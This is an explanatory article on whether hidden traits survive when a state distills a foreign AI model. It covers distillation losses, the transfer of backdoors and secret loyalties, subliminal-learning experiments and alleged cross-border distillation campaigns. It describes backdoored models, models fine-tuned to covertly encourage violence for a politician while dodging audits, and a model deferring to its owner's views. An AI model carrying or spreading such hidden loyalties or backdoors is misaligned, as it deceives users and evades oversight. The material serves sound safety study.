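# Do hidden traits survive when a state distills a foreign AI model?

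## What distillation copies and what a hidden trait is

Knowledge distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, describes distillation as a cheap way to move skills from a large, expensive model into a smaller one with little loss of performance. Developers routinely distill their own models, but the technique also works across companies and borders. US developers have accused Chinese laboratories of distilling their models without permission.

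An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, contains billions of numbers that nobody can fully interpret. Distillation lets an adopting state (a state whose government or firms build a domestic model from a foreign one) avoid using those numbers. The government or its firms collect the foreign model's answers and train their own model on them. This appeals to governments that distrust the foreign model, but there is dispute over whether training on its answers also passes on unwanted behavior.

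### Training on text and training on probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Teacher and student models usually start as a base model, a pretrained model that developers specialize through further training or prompting.

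Sequence distillation uses only the text. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, worked it out for machine translation: they trained a large teacher, ran it over the source sentences in their training set, and trained a small student on the resulting translations as if human translators had written them. Their best student ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss of quality. With a chatbot the recipe is the same. Write cₜ for the prompt plus the answer up to position t, yₜ for the token that the teacher produced there, and p for the student's probabilities. The loss, the quantity that training drives down, is the cross-entropy on the sampled tokens:

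L(sequence) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | cₜ)

It is small when the student gives high probability to each token the teacher actually produced. Nothing else about the teacher enters the formula.

Logit distillation replaces the single token with the teacher's whole distribution, q. (Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.) The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, summed over every token a in the vocabulary:

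L(logit) = Σₜ Σₐ q(a | cₜ) · log [ q(a | cₜ) / p(a | cₜ) ]

Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, note that this equals cross-entropy against the teacher's probabilities, minus a term that the student cannot affect. The two losses are therefore closely related, but they differ in how much of the teacher each exposes.

A single-token example shows by how much. Suppose a user asks where a shipping firm should open its next office, and the answer so far is "The best choice is". Teacher A has no particular leaning, while Teacher B leans mildly toward Latvia. The numbers below are invented. "Push" is the target probability of a token minus the student's current probability, and it gives the direction in which one training step moves the student's score for that token.

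| Next token | Teacher A | Teacher B | Student before training | Push from the text "Hamburg" | Push from A's probabilities | Push from B's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.40 | +0.60 | +0.20 | +0.17 |
| Genoa | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Oslo | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Riga | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.02 |

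Both teachers answer "Hamburg" more often than anything else. When they do, the sequence loss is −log 0.40, or about 0.92, and the student gets the same update from either teacher, so that one answer contains no information about Latvia. The update also lowers the other cities in proportion to the probabilities the student already gave them, because the text doesn't show how the teacher ranked them. The logit loss, by contrast, is 0.094 for Teacher A and 0.069 for Teacher B, and the two updates differ only for Hamburg and Riga. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same point with a picture of a cat: a teacher that assigns 0.72 to cat, 0.20 to fox, 0.06 to dog and 0.02 to rabbit passes on a resemblance to foxes that the label "cat" leaves out.

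Text can still reveal the leaning, given enough answers. Teacher B writes "Riga" eight times in a hundred, and Teacher A five. Averaged over many sampled answers, the push from text equals the push from the probabilities; Kim and Rush mention in a footnote that sampling from the teacher estimates the full sequence loss. But text is noisier, so someone counting answers to this one prompt would need about 210 of them before the gap between 5 and 8 percent reached two standard errors. The two pushes are also no longer equal if the teacher's owner always returns the most likely answer or removes unlikely tokens before sampling, because "Riga" then never appears. Kim and Rush trained on one high-probability translation per sentence, and in their German–English data a single such translation accounted for only 1.3 percent of the teacher's probability on average.

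The loss an adopting state can use depends on what the teacher's owner releases. Commercial interfaces to frontier models normally return only text, so *SODA* (2026), a method for distilling from such models, does not use the teacher's probabilities. Logit distillation normally requires the teacher's weights. It also requires the two models to share a vocabulary, as *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) notes. A state whose own model splits text into different tokens therefore cannot apply the formula above unmodified, even to an open-weight teacher.

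On-policy distillation divides the work differently: the student writes the answer, and the teacher scores it token by token. The motive is practical. A student that has only ever trained on the teacher's good answers has had no guidance on how to continue after a mistake of its own, and Song and Zheng cite a result from imitation learning in which the cost of small errors can, in the worst case, grow with the square of the sequence's length. The usual loss, given in *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), swaps the two distributions and runs along the student's own text:

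L(on-policy) = Σₜ Σₐ p(a | cₜ) · log [ p(a | cₜ) / q(a | cₜ) ]

Some implementations simplify this to a reward on the one token the student wrote, log(q/p), which *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) describes as measuring how much the teacher favors that token. In the invented example, a student that wrote "Riga" would receive −0.69 from Teacher A and −0.22 from Teacher B. The rewards pass on B's leaning even though B wrote none of the training text, so anyone who checked that text for signs of foreign influence would find only the student's own words.

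### Dispositions, skills and backdoors

A hidden trait is a disposition, skill or triggered behavior of the teacher that its outputs do not visibly show. Whether a trait is hidden depends on which outputs someone looks at. A teacher that favors one country whenever trade comes up may show no sign of it when solving equations, and a state that wants a mathematics model may collect only those solutions.

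Favoring a country is a standing disposition, meaning that no special input is needed to trigger it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with AI models, ranks systematic political bias, such as sentiment in favor of the Chinese Communist Party, as the least worrying way to subvert a model because standard evaluations detect it fairly easily. But an evaluator would have to ask about politics to detect it.

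A state distills a foreign model to copy its skills, but a student can also pick up a skill from text that doesn't appear to teach it. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher on practice questions from ARC-Challenge, a science exam for AI models. They then had it answer everyday instructions from Dolly, a public collection, and trained students only on the text of those answers, a method called sequence distillation. A student built on Qwen3-0.6B, a smaller relative of the teacher's base model Qwen3-1.7B, rose from 50.0 to 57.3 percent on exam questions that the teacher had not trained on. A control student, trained the same way by a teacher without the exam practice, scored 49.2 percent. Two students from the Gemma family improved by less than one point each, so the gain does not extend to all models.

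A backdoor is a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare word, a date or a topic. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) counts a backdoor as successful if the behavior appears when the trigger does and the model behaves normally otherwise. One of the backdoors tested in the paper responds to the phrase "Current year: 2024". Without the trigger, a teacher with a well-made backdoor gives answers close to those of a clean model, so an ordinary distillation dataset may contain almost nothing from which a student could learn the backdoor.

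A secret loyalty is a disposition or backdoor that serves a particular actor. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls that actor the principal, which can be a state, a company or a single executive. It also requires that someone caused the loyalty on purpose and that the people who use, operate or audit the model have not been told. The loyalty may activate only when the model receives a password, or it may lead the model to look for ways to help its principal in every conversation. The resulting behavior can be one fixed action or whatever the model calculates would help most. Banerjee and Aarne use the term only for models that scheme without any trigger, and wrote that models at the time lacked the ability to do so. The wider definition suits distillation better, because a password-triggered backdoor and a constant leaning have very different chances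 of passing to a student model.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built a case that falls between those extremes. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes to encourage violence or sabotage on behalf of one politician, but only if the user already held extreme views that would benefit that politician. The trigger is the user's views rather than a fixed phrase. The models encouraged such acts in about 70 percent of matching conversations, at most 2.5 percent of those where the user's views did not fit, and at most 1 percent of those about a different politician. Because the loyalty was installed by direct fine-tuning on some 60,000 synthetic conversations, the result shows that a teacher could carry such a trait but leaves open whether a student would pick it up.

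A trait can matter even if nobody planted it. In July 2025, xAI's model Grok 4 was found to consult Elon Musk's stated views before answering some political questions, which xAI described as unintended. Under the definition above, this behavior is a secret loyalty only if someone intended it, but a state that distilled the model would have the same reason to care either way.

### Two opposed expectations

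A state that copies no foreign weights might be expected not to import anything hidden in them. The trait is in the parameters, which stay abroad, and the state receives only text that its staff requested and can read, filter or discard. Some evidence supports this. De Muri and colleagues distilled six backdoored Llama 2 models into a clean model of the same family, using the teachers' probabilities as well as their text. With the trigger present, the teachers complied with 10 to 93 percent of harmful requests and the students with fewer than 6 percent. The researchers warn against taking comfort from this, since a trigger they designed with distillation in mind transferred far better. Distillation can lose even properties that developers want to keep. *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (2021) reports that standard distillation of image classifiers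 fails to preserve a teacher's resistance to images altered to fool it.

One might instead expect a student to copy everything about its teacher. If two networks agree closely on enough inputs, they probably draw their distinctions in similar places, and should then agree on inputs that nobody tried. Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, found this in image classifiers. They trained a teacher to give a picture the same label after its colors changed, then distilled it into a smaller network that never saw a recolored picture. The student's labels stayed the same in 82.1 percent of cases, against 71.3 percent for a network trained without a teacher. Students' scores dropped considerably when their teacher lacked the color training, which leaves little reason to credit distillation in general for the gain. They also report that an otherwise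 fair student can take on the biases of an unfair teacher. However, these students were trained to match the teacher's probabilities, which contain more information than a commercial customer gets.

Neither expectation holds as a general rule. The argument from weights is incomplete because the teacher's weights determine its outputs, and training computes the student's weights from those outputs, so the teacher's weights still affect the student's indirectly. The argument from imitation fails to hold generally because every loss above sums only over contexts that come up in training, and the student can acquire the teacher's behavior in other contexts only by generalizing. A leaning that slightly shifts thousands of ordinary answers is therefore much more likely to transfer than a reaction to a password that no training prompt contains.

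Whether a hidden trait survives therefore depends on the kind of trait and on whether the student learns from the teacher's text or its probabilities. Mansurov and colleagues varied both. Besides the exam skill, they gave teachers a backdoor that made them refuse any request containing the trigger. Students that learned from text answers to the Dolly prompts refused 1.1 percent of triggered requests on average, about the same as before training, although some students had picked up the exam skill from text. Students that learned from the teachers' probabilities on those prompts refused 57.5 percent on average.

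Inheritance may also depend on whether the teacher and student share a base model. Ojha and colleagues saw much weaker inheritance, and sometimes none, when the teacher was a transformer and the student a convolutional network, an older design for images. In language models, experiments that passed a teacher's preferences to a student through lists of numbers have depended on a shared base model. The refusal backdoor fits this pattern. Under logit distillation, it reached 69.0 and 85.5 percent in students with the same base model as their teacher, and 19.0 and 56.5 percent in students built on smaller models of the same families, though the latter students differed from their teachers in size as well as base model.

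## Who distills foreign models, and by what route

States use foreign models in two main ways. According to US companies and the US government, Chinese laboratories have collected the text that closed American models return to customers and trained their own models on it. Publicly funded developers in the United Arab Emirates, Singapore and Japan have started from open-weight models released by foreign firms, sometimes adding text from a second foreign model. A laboratory using the first route has its own base model and takes only text from the foreign one, whereas a developer using the second starts with whatever the foreign weights contain.

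### The accusations against Chinese laboratories

The public dispute began with DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou whose model R1 came close to OpenAI's best in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Within days, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, but gave no details. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's security researchers had seen accounts they linked to DeepSeek take large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface in late 2024.

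OpenAI gave more detail a year later, in a letter of 12 February 2026 to the House Select Committee on China. It wrote that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions by using intermediaries that hid where the requests came from, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of US models for distillation.

Eleven days later, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, accused three laboratories of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. By comparison, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples when it openly distilled R1 into smaller models. Its alleged exchanges with Claude amount to less than a fifth of that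 number, and MiniMax's to about sixteen times that number.

The exchanges also differed in what they would teach a student. Most of what Anthropic describes is ordinary sequence distillation, in which the student trains on Claude's answers to coding and tool-use tasks and on its written-out reasoning. But DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a rubric, so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model writes its own answers and training favors those that score well. A student trained this way learns Claude's preferences among answers without ever training on Claude's words. DeepSeek also, by Anthropic's account, asked Claude for "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer away from such topics. These requests ran against Claude's own leanings, so a student trained on the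 replies would acquire the disposition DeepSeek asked for rather than Claude's.

In a memo to federal agencies on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale" campaigns, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in a cable, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*.

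In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba, the maker of the Qwen models, of conducting 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. By September, its figure for Alibaba was more than 151 million, covering May to July. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the other totals from Anthropic's September report: over 23 million exchanges for Moonshot between May and July, 12.1 million for DeepSeek in fourteen days of July, and 3.4 million for Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, in June and July. Anthropic named at least seven laboratories in all, including Xiaomi and SenseTime. It also said Alibaba had turned Claude's reasoning into fine-tuning data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

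In one allegation from the September report, the prompts came from customers. Infobae reports that Moonshot forwarded about 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented Claude's answers as those of its own model, Kimi. DeepSeek allegedly did something similar. If either company also trained on those answers, its training data would cover whatever users asked about, including politics, health and personal advice. Claude's opinions would have far more chances to appear in those answers than in answers to prompts written to extract coding skill.

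On 8 September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and lists the American models each allegedly used. The agencies describe distillation as the "critical core" of these companies' development and recommend that US companies subtly alter responses to suspected distillers. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the advisory the government's most detailed public accounting to date.

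The agencies' list of what DeepSeek wanted is wider than Anthropic's. Besides agentic functions, it includes legal work, creative and occupational writing, question answering and "coach/assistant capabilities". Like the forwarded requests, prompts for these other tasks give a hidden disposition more opportunity to appear.

Since then, the owners of the teacher models have reported that extraction is falling. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* gave "early evidence" of a 90 to 99 percent drop in the data that distillers harvest from Claude. The figure probably describes reasoning rather than all text. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, quotes Anthropic as saying that the number of reasoning tokens extracted is "10 to 100 times lower" than before, which is the same range. Extraction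 of ordinary answers may have fallen by less.

The October figure also calls for caution because it covers only Anthropic's own platform, while distillers spread their traffic over several providers, and because a company can count only the extraction it recognizes. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that Anthropic expects a lasting contest in which each side adapts to the other, and that it has not yet faced a very sophisticated, persistent attempt to evade the new defenses. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports a comparable result from a test instead of live traffic. Automated attackers recovered the model's protected reasoning in 54.0 percent of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and in 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra with newer ones.

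These restrictions affect what a new distiller would get, but they don't take away text that a state has already collected. In its research on distillation, OpenAI treats final answers, reasoning summaries and tool interactions as the content a user normally sees, and studies exact reasoning traces as an addition to it. Losing the traces makes skills harder to copy, since a trace can contain steps that the answer omits. It may not make a disposition harder to copy, because a disposition can show in the answers alone.

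### How much of this is evidence

Anthropic says it identified those responsible by comparing network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and in some cases by checking its conclusions with other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared MiniMax's traffic with that company's product roadmap. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, nearly half of the traffic moved to it within 24 hours. Such evidence would identify a customer, and Anthropic is in a position to see it. But Anthropic released only descriptions and totals, not the underlying records, so outsiders cannot verify its conclusions.

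In *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank with little sympathy for the Chinese firms, calls these figures provider-reported allegations, not independently verified counts. The figures also cover overlapping periods. Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges run to 5 June and its 151 million cover May to July, so adding the two would count some exchanges twice.

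Even an exact count of exchanges would establish only that a company collected text, not whether the text was used in training, for which model, or at what stage. Anthropic's claim about Qwen 3.5 to 3.7 goes further than the February charges because it ties the text to named student models. The February post also shows a commercial and political interest. In it, Anthropic argues that distillation undermines US export controls on chips, which the company supports, and that the discovery of distillation strengthens the case for them. This interest is a reason to want someone else to check the numbers, though not a reason to think they are false.

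Independent writers mostly accept that distillation happens but dispute how much it explains Chinese companies' progress. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, told a Senate committee in April that there is "strong evidence" that Chinese companies distill American models. She also called distillation far from the only factor in their progress (Toner, 2026). Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the quantity of distilled text as a crude measure of impact, because text from a given teacher sometimes makes a student worse and fitting it into a training process takes research. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before they impose new restrictions.

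Benchmark scores cannot separate Chinese engineering from gains due to distillation, as the think tank SCSP notes. SCSP tracks the gap between the best American and Chinese models on an index that combines more than 50 tests. The gap fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then widened to 9 by November 2025. It widened while the alleged distillation campaigns grew, but this does not settle whether the three agencies are right that distillation is the core of Chinese development. The leading American models also improved in that period, and Chinese developers could only distill models already on sale.

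The agencies' remarks on cost have a similar weakness. When DeepSeek published its widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million in the V3 technical report, it stated that the number covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments, including experiments on data. The agencies still call the number misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data.

### The dates in the September advisory

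NSA, CISA and FBI write in the advisory that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September.

DeepSeek has used the name V3 for a series of models, all descended from the base model it released in December 2024. This could in principle account for the later teachers:

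| Teacher on the agencies' list | Teacher's release | DeepSeek models released later in the R1 and V3 series |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | All, including the original V3 (December 2024) and R1 (January 2025) |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | The updated V3 of March 2025, the updated R1 of May 2025, and everything after |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | V3.1 (21 August), V3.1-Terminus (22 September), V3.2-Exp (29 September), V3.2 (December) |
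| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2 (December) |

The later versions could therefore explain the models named in the entry. DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 for V3.1-Terminus or V3.2, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for V3.2. V3.1 came out only two weeks after GPT-5, which leaves little time to collect text and train on it. But no version of V3 can explain the period, because GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had not been released by the middle of 2025, and the agencies do not allege that DeepSeek had access before release. Either the campaign lasted until at least the autumn or some of the names are wrong.

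The simplest explanation is that the drafters merged a longer list of models with an older date range. This doesn't undermine the general accusation, but it makes the entry a poor guide to which teacher shaped which student, which someone would need to know to look for an inherited trait. Of the twelve teachers listed, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o had certainly come out before the original R1, the model that started the dispute. "GPT-4 Mini", a name OpenAI did not use, may be a third. The other nine cannot have contributed to R1.

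The list of Moonshot's teachers includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Moonshot needed no fraudulent accounts to use it and could have read its output probabilities directly, although these would have been harder to use because Kimi and gpt-oss have different vocabularies. The agencies do not distinguish this case from the closed models on the list.

### What Beijing and the companies reply

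Beijing rejects the accusations. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the September advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. None of the six companies answered requests for comment. The Next Web also notes that the agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying the government directed them.

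DeepSeek has given one substantive answer, though it predates most of the charges. When *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek added an account of its training data. The company said V3's base model learned from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that it had not deliberately included text generated by OpenAI's models in the final phase of pretraining. But it acknowledged that some of the web pages contained many answers written by those models, so the base model might have absorbed knowledge from them indirectly.

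If that is true, foreign output can reach a student by a third route, without anyone deciding to distill. A developer who gathers text from the open web after 2022 also gathers the output of foreign chatbots. The amount from each teacher is probably small and mixed with other text, but it enters during pretraining, before anyone has thought about which teachers to trust. This also weakens a common form of evidence for deliberate distillation, since a model that calls itself ChatGPT or Claude may have picked up the name from web pages. DeepSeek's statement gives less information about the later stages of training, where most deliberate distillation would take place, and none about the models it has released since.

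Critics also accuse OpenAI and Anthropic of hypocrisy, because both trained their own models on enormous amounts of other people's writing without asking. The New York Times sued OpenAI over this in 2023. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but that keeping the pirated copies was not. The companies answer that distillers break the terms they agreed to and use false identities. SCSP also considers authorization the key distinction. This dispute has no bearing on what a student model inherits, because the student learns the same things from the same answers whether or not they were lawfully obtained.

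One point in the accusations does concern inheritance. Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards, and OpenAI worries that a student could learn dangerous skills without them. Both companies thus expect skills to survive distillation and refusals to be lost. A separate filter that blocks requests before they reach the teacher is certain to be lost, because it is not part of the teacher's own behavior. A refusal that the teacher writes itself is ordinary text, so a student could learn it. Whether it does depends on the prompts, and a distiller who asks mainly for working code will collect few refusals.

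All six firms in the advisory pretrain their own models from scratch, so the student's base model is most likely the firm's own. The student is trained on the teacher's text. Anthropic and the agencies don't mention token probabilities in their descriptions, although OpenAI's API has let customers request the probabilities of up to twenty of the most likely tokens for some models, including GPT-4o. If the allegations are right, the largest known cases of cross-border distillation involve sampled text and a student whose base model differs from the teacher's. The experiments described so far suggest that backdoors are harder to transfer under these conditions.

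### Distillation from open weights

DeepSeek was encouraging others to distill R1 at the same time as OpenAI was complaining about DeepSeek. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1's weights under a license that explicitly allows people to train other models on its outputs, and it published six student models of its own. According to its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company had its models produce about 800,000 examples, including some 600,000 reasoning problems whose solutions it had filtered for correctness. It then fine-tuned four Qwen2.5 models and two of Meta's Llama 3 models on these examples, with no further reinforcement learning.

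DeepSeek owned R1 and could have used its output probabilities, but it trained the students on R1's text. The standard logit loss would not have worked, because R1 and its students have different vocabularies. The students also have different base models from R1, which was built on DeepSeek's V3 base. Since both the open and closed routes can provide text, they can supply the same kind of training data. The open route differs in letting the distiller ask the teacher unlimited questions and inspect it.

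Distillation appeals to anyone with a modest budget because it can produce a better model than reinforcement learning for less money. DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 72.6 percent of the problems on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. When DeepSeek trained the same Qwen base by large-scale reinforcement learning without a teacher, the resulting model solved 47.0 percent.

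### National models built on foreign weights

The United Arab Emirates used a similar method for K2 Think, a reasoning model. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed university in Abu Dhabi, released it with the technology group G42 in September 2025. The technical report, *K2-Think* (2025), names Qwen2.5-32B as the base model. The developers first fine-tuned it on long worked solutions, then applied reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

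The worked solutions came from a public dataset written by AM-Thinking-v1, which a Chinese team built from Qwen2.5-32B, the same base model as K2 Think. As the previous section noted, preferences have passed through number lists in experiments only when teacher and student shared a base model. K2 Think's developers used only text, and nobody has reported a hidden trait in AM-Thinking-v1. But if it had one, K2 Think would be more likely to inherit it than any of the Chinese models in the American accusations.

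The same Qwen weights are a more direct source of hidden traits. Any trait that Alibaba's training had put into Qwen2.5-32B would have been in K2 Think from the start and would have stayed unless fine-tuning removed it. K2 Think V2, released in January 2026, instead uses a 70-billion-parameter base model that the university trained itself.

In Japan, the Institute of Science Tokyo and the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, a public research body, built Llama 3.1 Swallow using models from two American companies. They started with Meta's Llama 3.1 and continued its pretraining on Japanese text. For a later version that follows instructions, they translated questions from a public collection of chatbot conversations into Japanese and fine-tuned Swallow on answers generated by Google's open-weight Gemma 2 27B. Swallow and its teacher, Gemma, therefore come from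 different base models.

Singapore's SEA-LION project shows that a national program can build on foreign models without a teacher in this sense. The government-funded AI Singapore trained its first models from scratch, then switched to adapting foreign ones for Southeast Asian languages. Its third generation used Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. The fourth includes one version based on Google's Gemma 3 27B and another, from November 2025, based on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which it trained further on more than 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text. Users can therefore choose an American or a Chinese base model under the same national name. Both versions start from the foreign firm's weights, so any trait already in those weights does not have to pass through outputs to reach the new model.

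In 2025, South Korea's government selected five teams to build national foundation models and required them to train the weights themselves. In January 2026 it dropped Naver Cloud, one of the country's largest technology firms, for failing that requirement. Naver had used the vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 to turn images into numbers its language model could process. The company said it had chosen a proven standard part and that its language model was its own.

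The Korean decision shows that a government can enforce a rule on weights. Outside engineers found the borrowed encoder by comparing its weights with Qwen's. The use of text from foreign models is harder to police because it leaves no copied weights to compare. Upstage, one of the three teams that passed, says in its Solar Open technical report that it synthesized 4.5 trillion tokens of training text, which some model must have generated. A state that bans foreign weights but not text from foreign models leaves open the route whose effects are harder to observe.

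The main cases compare as follows. The first row rests on allegations; the rest on what the developers themselves have published or acknowledged.

| Student | Student's base model | Foreign source | What the student's developers used | Same base as the teacher? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (alleged) | The firm's own | Mainly closed Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models | Text, including reasoning; for DeepSeek also grades | No |
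| DeepSeek's V3 base model | Itself | OpenAI models' answers on web pages | Text, by DeepSeek's account unintentionally | No |
| DeepSeek's six R1 students | Qwen2.5 or Llama 3 | R1 | Text, on top of Qwen or Llama weights | No |
| K2 Think (UAE) | Qwen2.5-32B | AM-Thinking-v1 | Text, on top of Qwen weights | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 Swallow (Japan) | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 2 27B | Text, on top of Llama weights | No |
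| SEA-LION, fourth generation (Singapore) | Gemma 3 27B or Qwen3-32B | The base models themselves | Weights | Not applicable |
| Naver Cloud's entry (South Korea) | Naver's own language model | Qwen2.5's vision encoder | Weights of one component | Not applicable |

No case in the table relies on a teacher's probabilities, even where the teacher's weights were free to download. According to their developers, no national model outside China was built the cautious way, with a domestic base model and only text taken from foreign models. Solar Open may come closest, depending on which models generated its synthetic data.

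These routes can also combine. If Anthropic is right that Alibaba trained Qwen 3.5 to 3.7 on Claude's reasoning, a country that builds on those Qwen weights would be affected by the choices of two foreign developers, though it selected only one. The national models above probably avoid this, because K2 Think's base dates from September 2024 and the Qwen version of SEA-LION uses weights from April 2025, while the NSA, CISA and FBI date Alibaba's distillation to late 2025. A national model built on a newer Qwen could be affected.

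## Experiments in which traits pass through unrelated data

A laboratory that wants only coding skill from a foreign model can request only code, but the model it trains on that code may still acquire the foreign model's other traits. In July 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a student model can learn a teacher model's traits from text unrelated to those traits, an effect they named subliminal learning. *Nature* published their work in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment, extended it to skills and conduct, and argued over how robust the effect is.

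### The original experiment

The best-known version uses a love of owls. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, followed the original procedure:

1. Researchers give a model a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, such as "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." This model is the teacher.
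2. They ask the teacher to continue short lists of random numbers.
3. They discard every reply that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers.
4. They fine-tune a student on the text that remains. The student starts as the same model as the teacher and never sees the system prompt.
5. They ask the student neutral questions, such as "In one word, what is your favorite animal?", and count how often it names the owl.

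The control student trains on number lists from the model without the system prompt. This comparison is necessary because training on numbers can change a model's answers regardless of the teacher's preference. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) trained students from 30 teachers, each of which preferred a different color. Their original model gave blue 88.5 percent of the probability among 30 colors. Early in training, blue's probability fell in the students of 29 of the 30 teachers.

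Cloud and colleagues also tested preferences for trees and a tendency toward harmful behavior, and used code and written-out reasoning as well as numbers. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) note in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that some of the teacher models acquired the trait through fine-tuning instead of a prompt. Those teachers are a better stand-in for a foreign model because its leanings would normally come from its training.

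*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models but inconsistent in the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B, where only preferences for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes passed to the student. The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student had different base models. OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service that Cloud and colleagues used for GPT-4.1, so outsiders cannot rerun the main experiments and must rely on open-weight models.

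### The replication with politicians and chess

In September 2026, van der Weijden and colleagues repeated the number experiment with ten animals, then added actors, politicians and a chess task. They used Qwen2.5-7B from China, Gemma3-4B from the United States and Ministral-8B from Europe. Each teacher wrote 30,000 completions, which the researchers filtered and cut to 10,000. They trained five students per trait on this text, each from the same base model as its teacher, and asked them 50 versions of the question about their favorite, 100 times each.

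In the most striking result, Qwen students trained only on numbers from a teacher that favored Donald Trump named him in about 78 percent of answers, compared with about 0.06 percent for control students. Some of the increase may come from students answering questions they would otherwise have refused. Qwen declined to name a favorite politician in 20 to 25 percent of cases before this training and less often afterward. But even if all those refusals had become answers of "Trump", most of the increase would remain.

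Van der Weijden and colleagues compare traits by their log-odds ratio. If p is the share of answers that name the target among the teacher's students and c is the share among control students, it is

log [ p / (1 − p) ] − log [ c / (1 − c) ]

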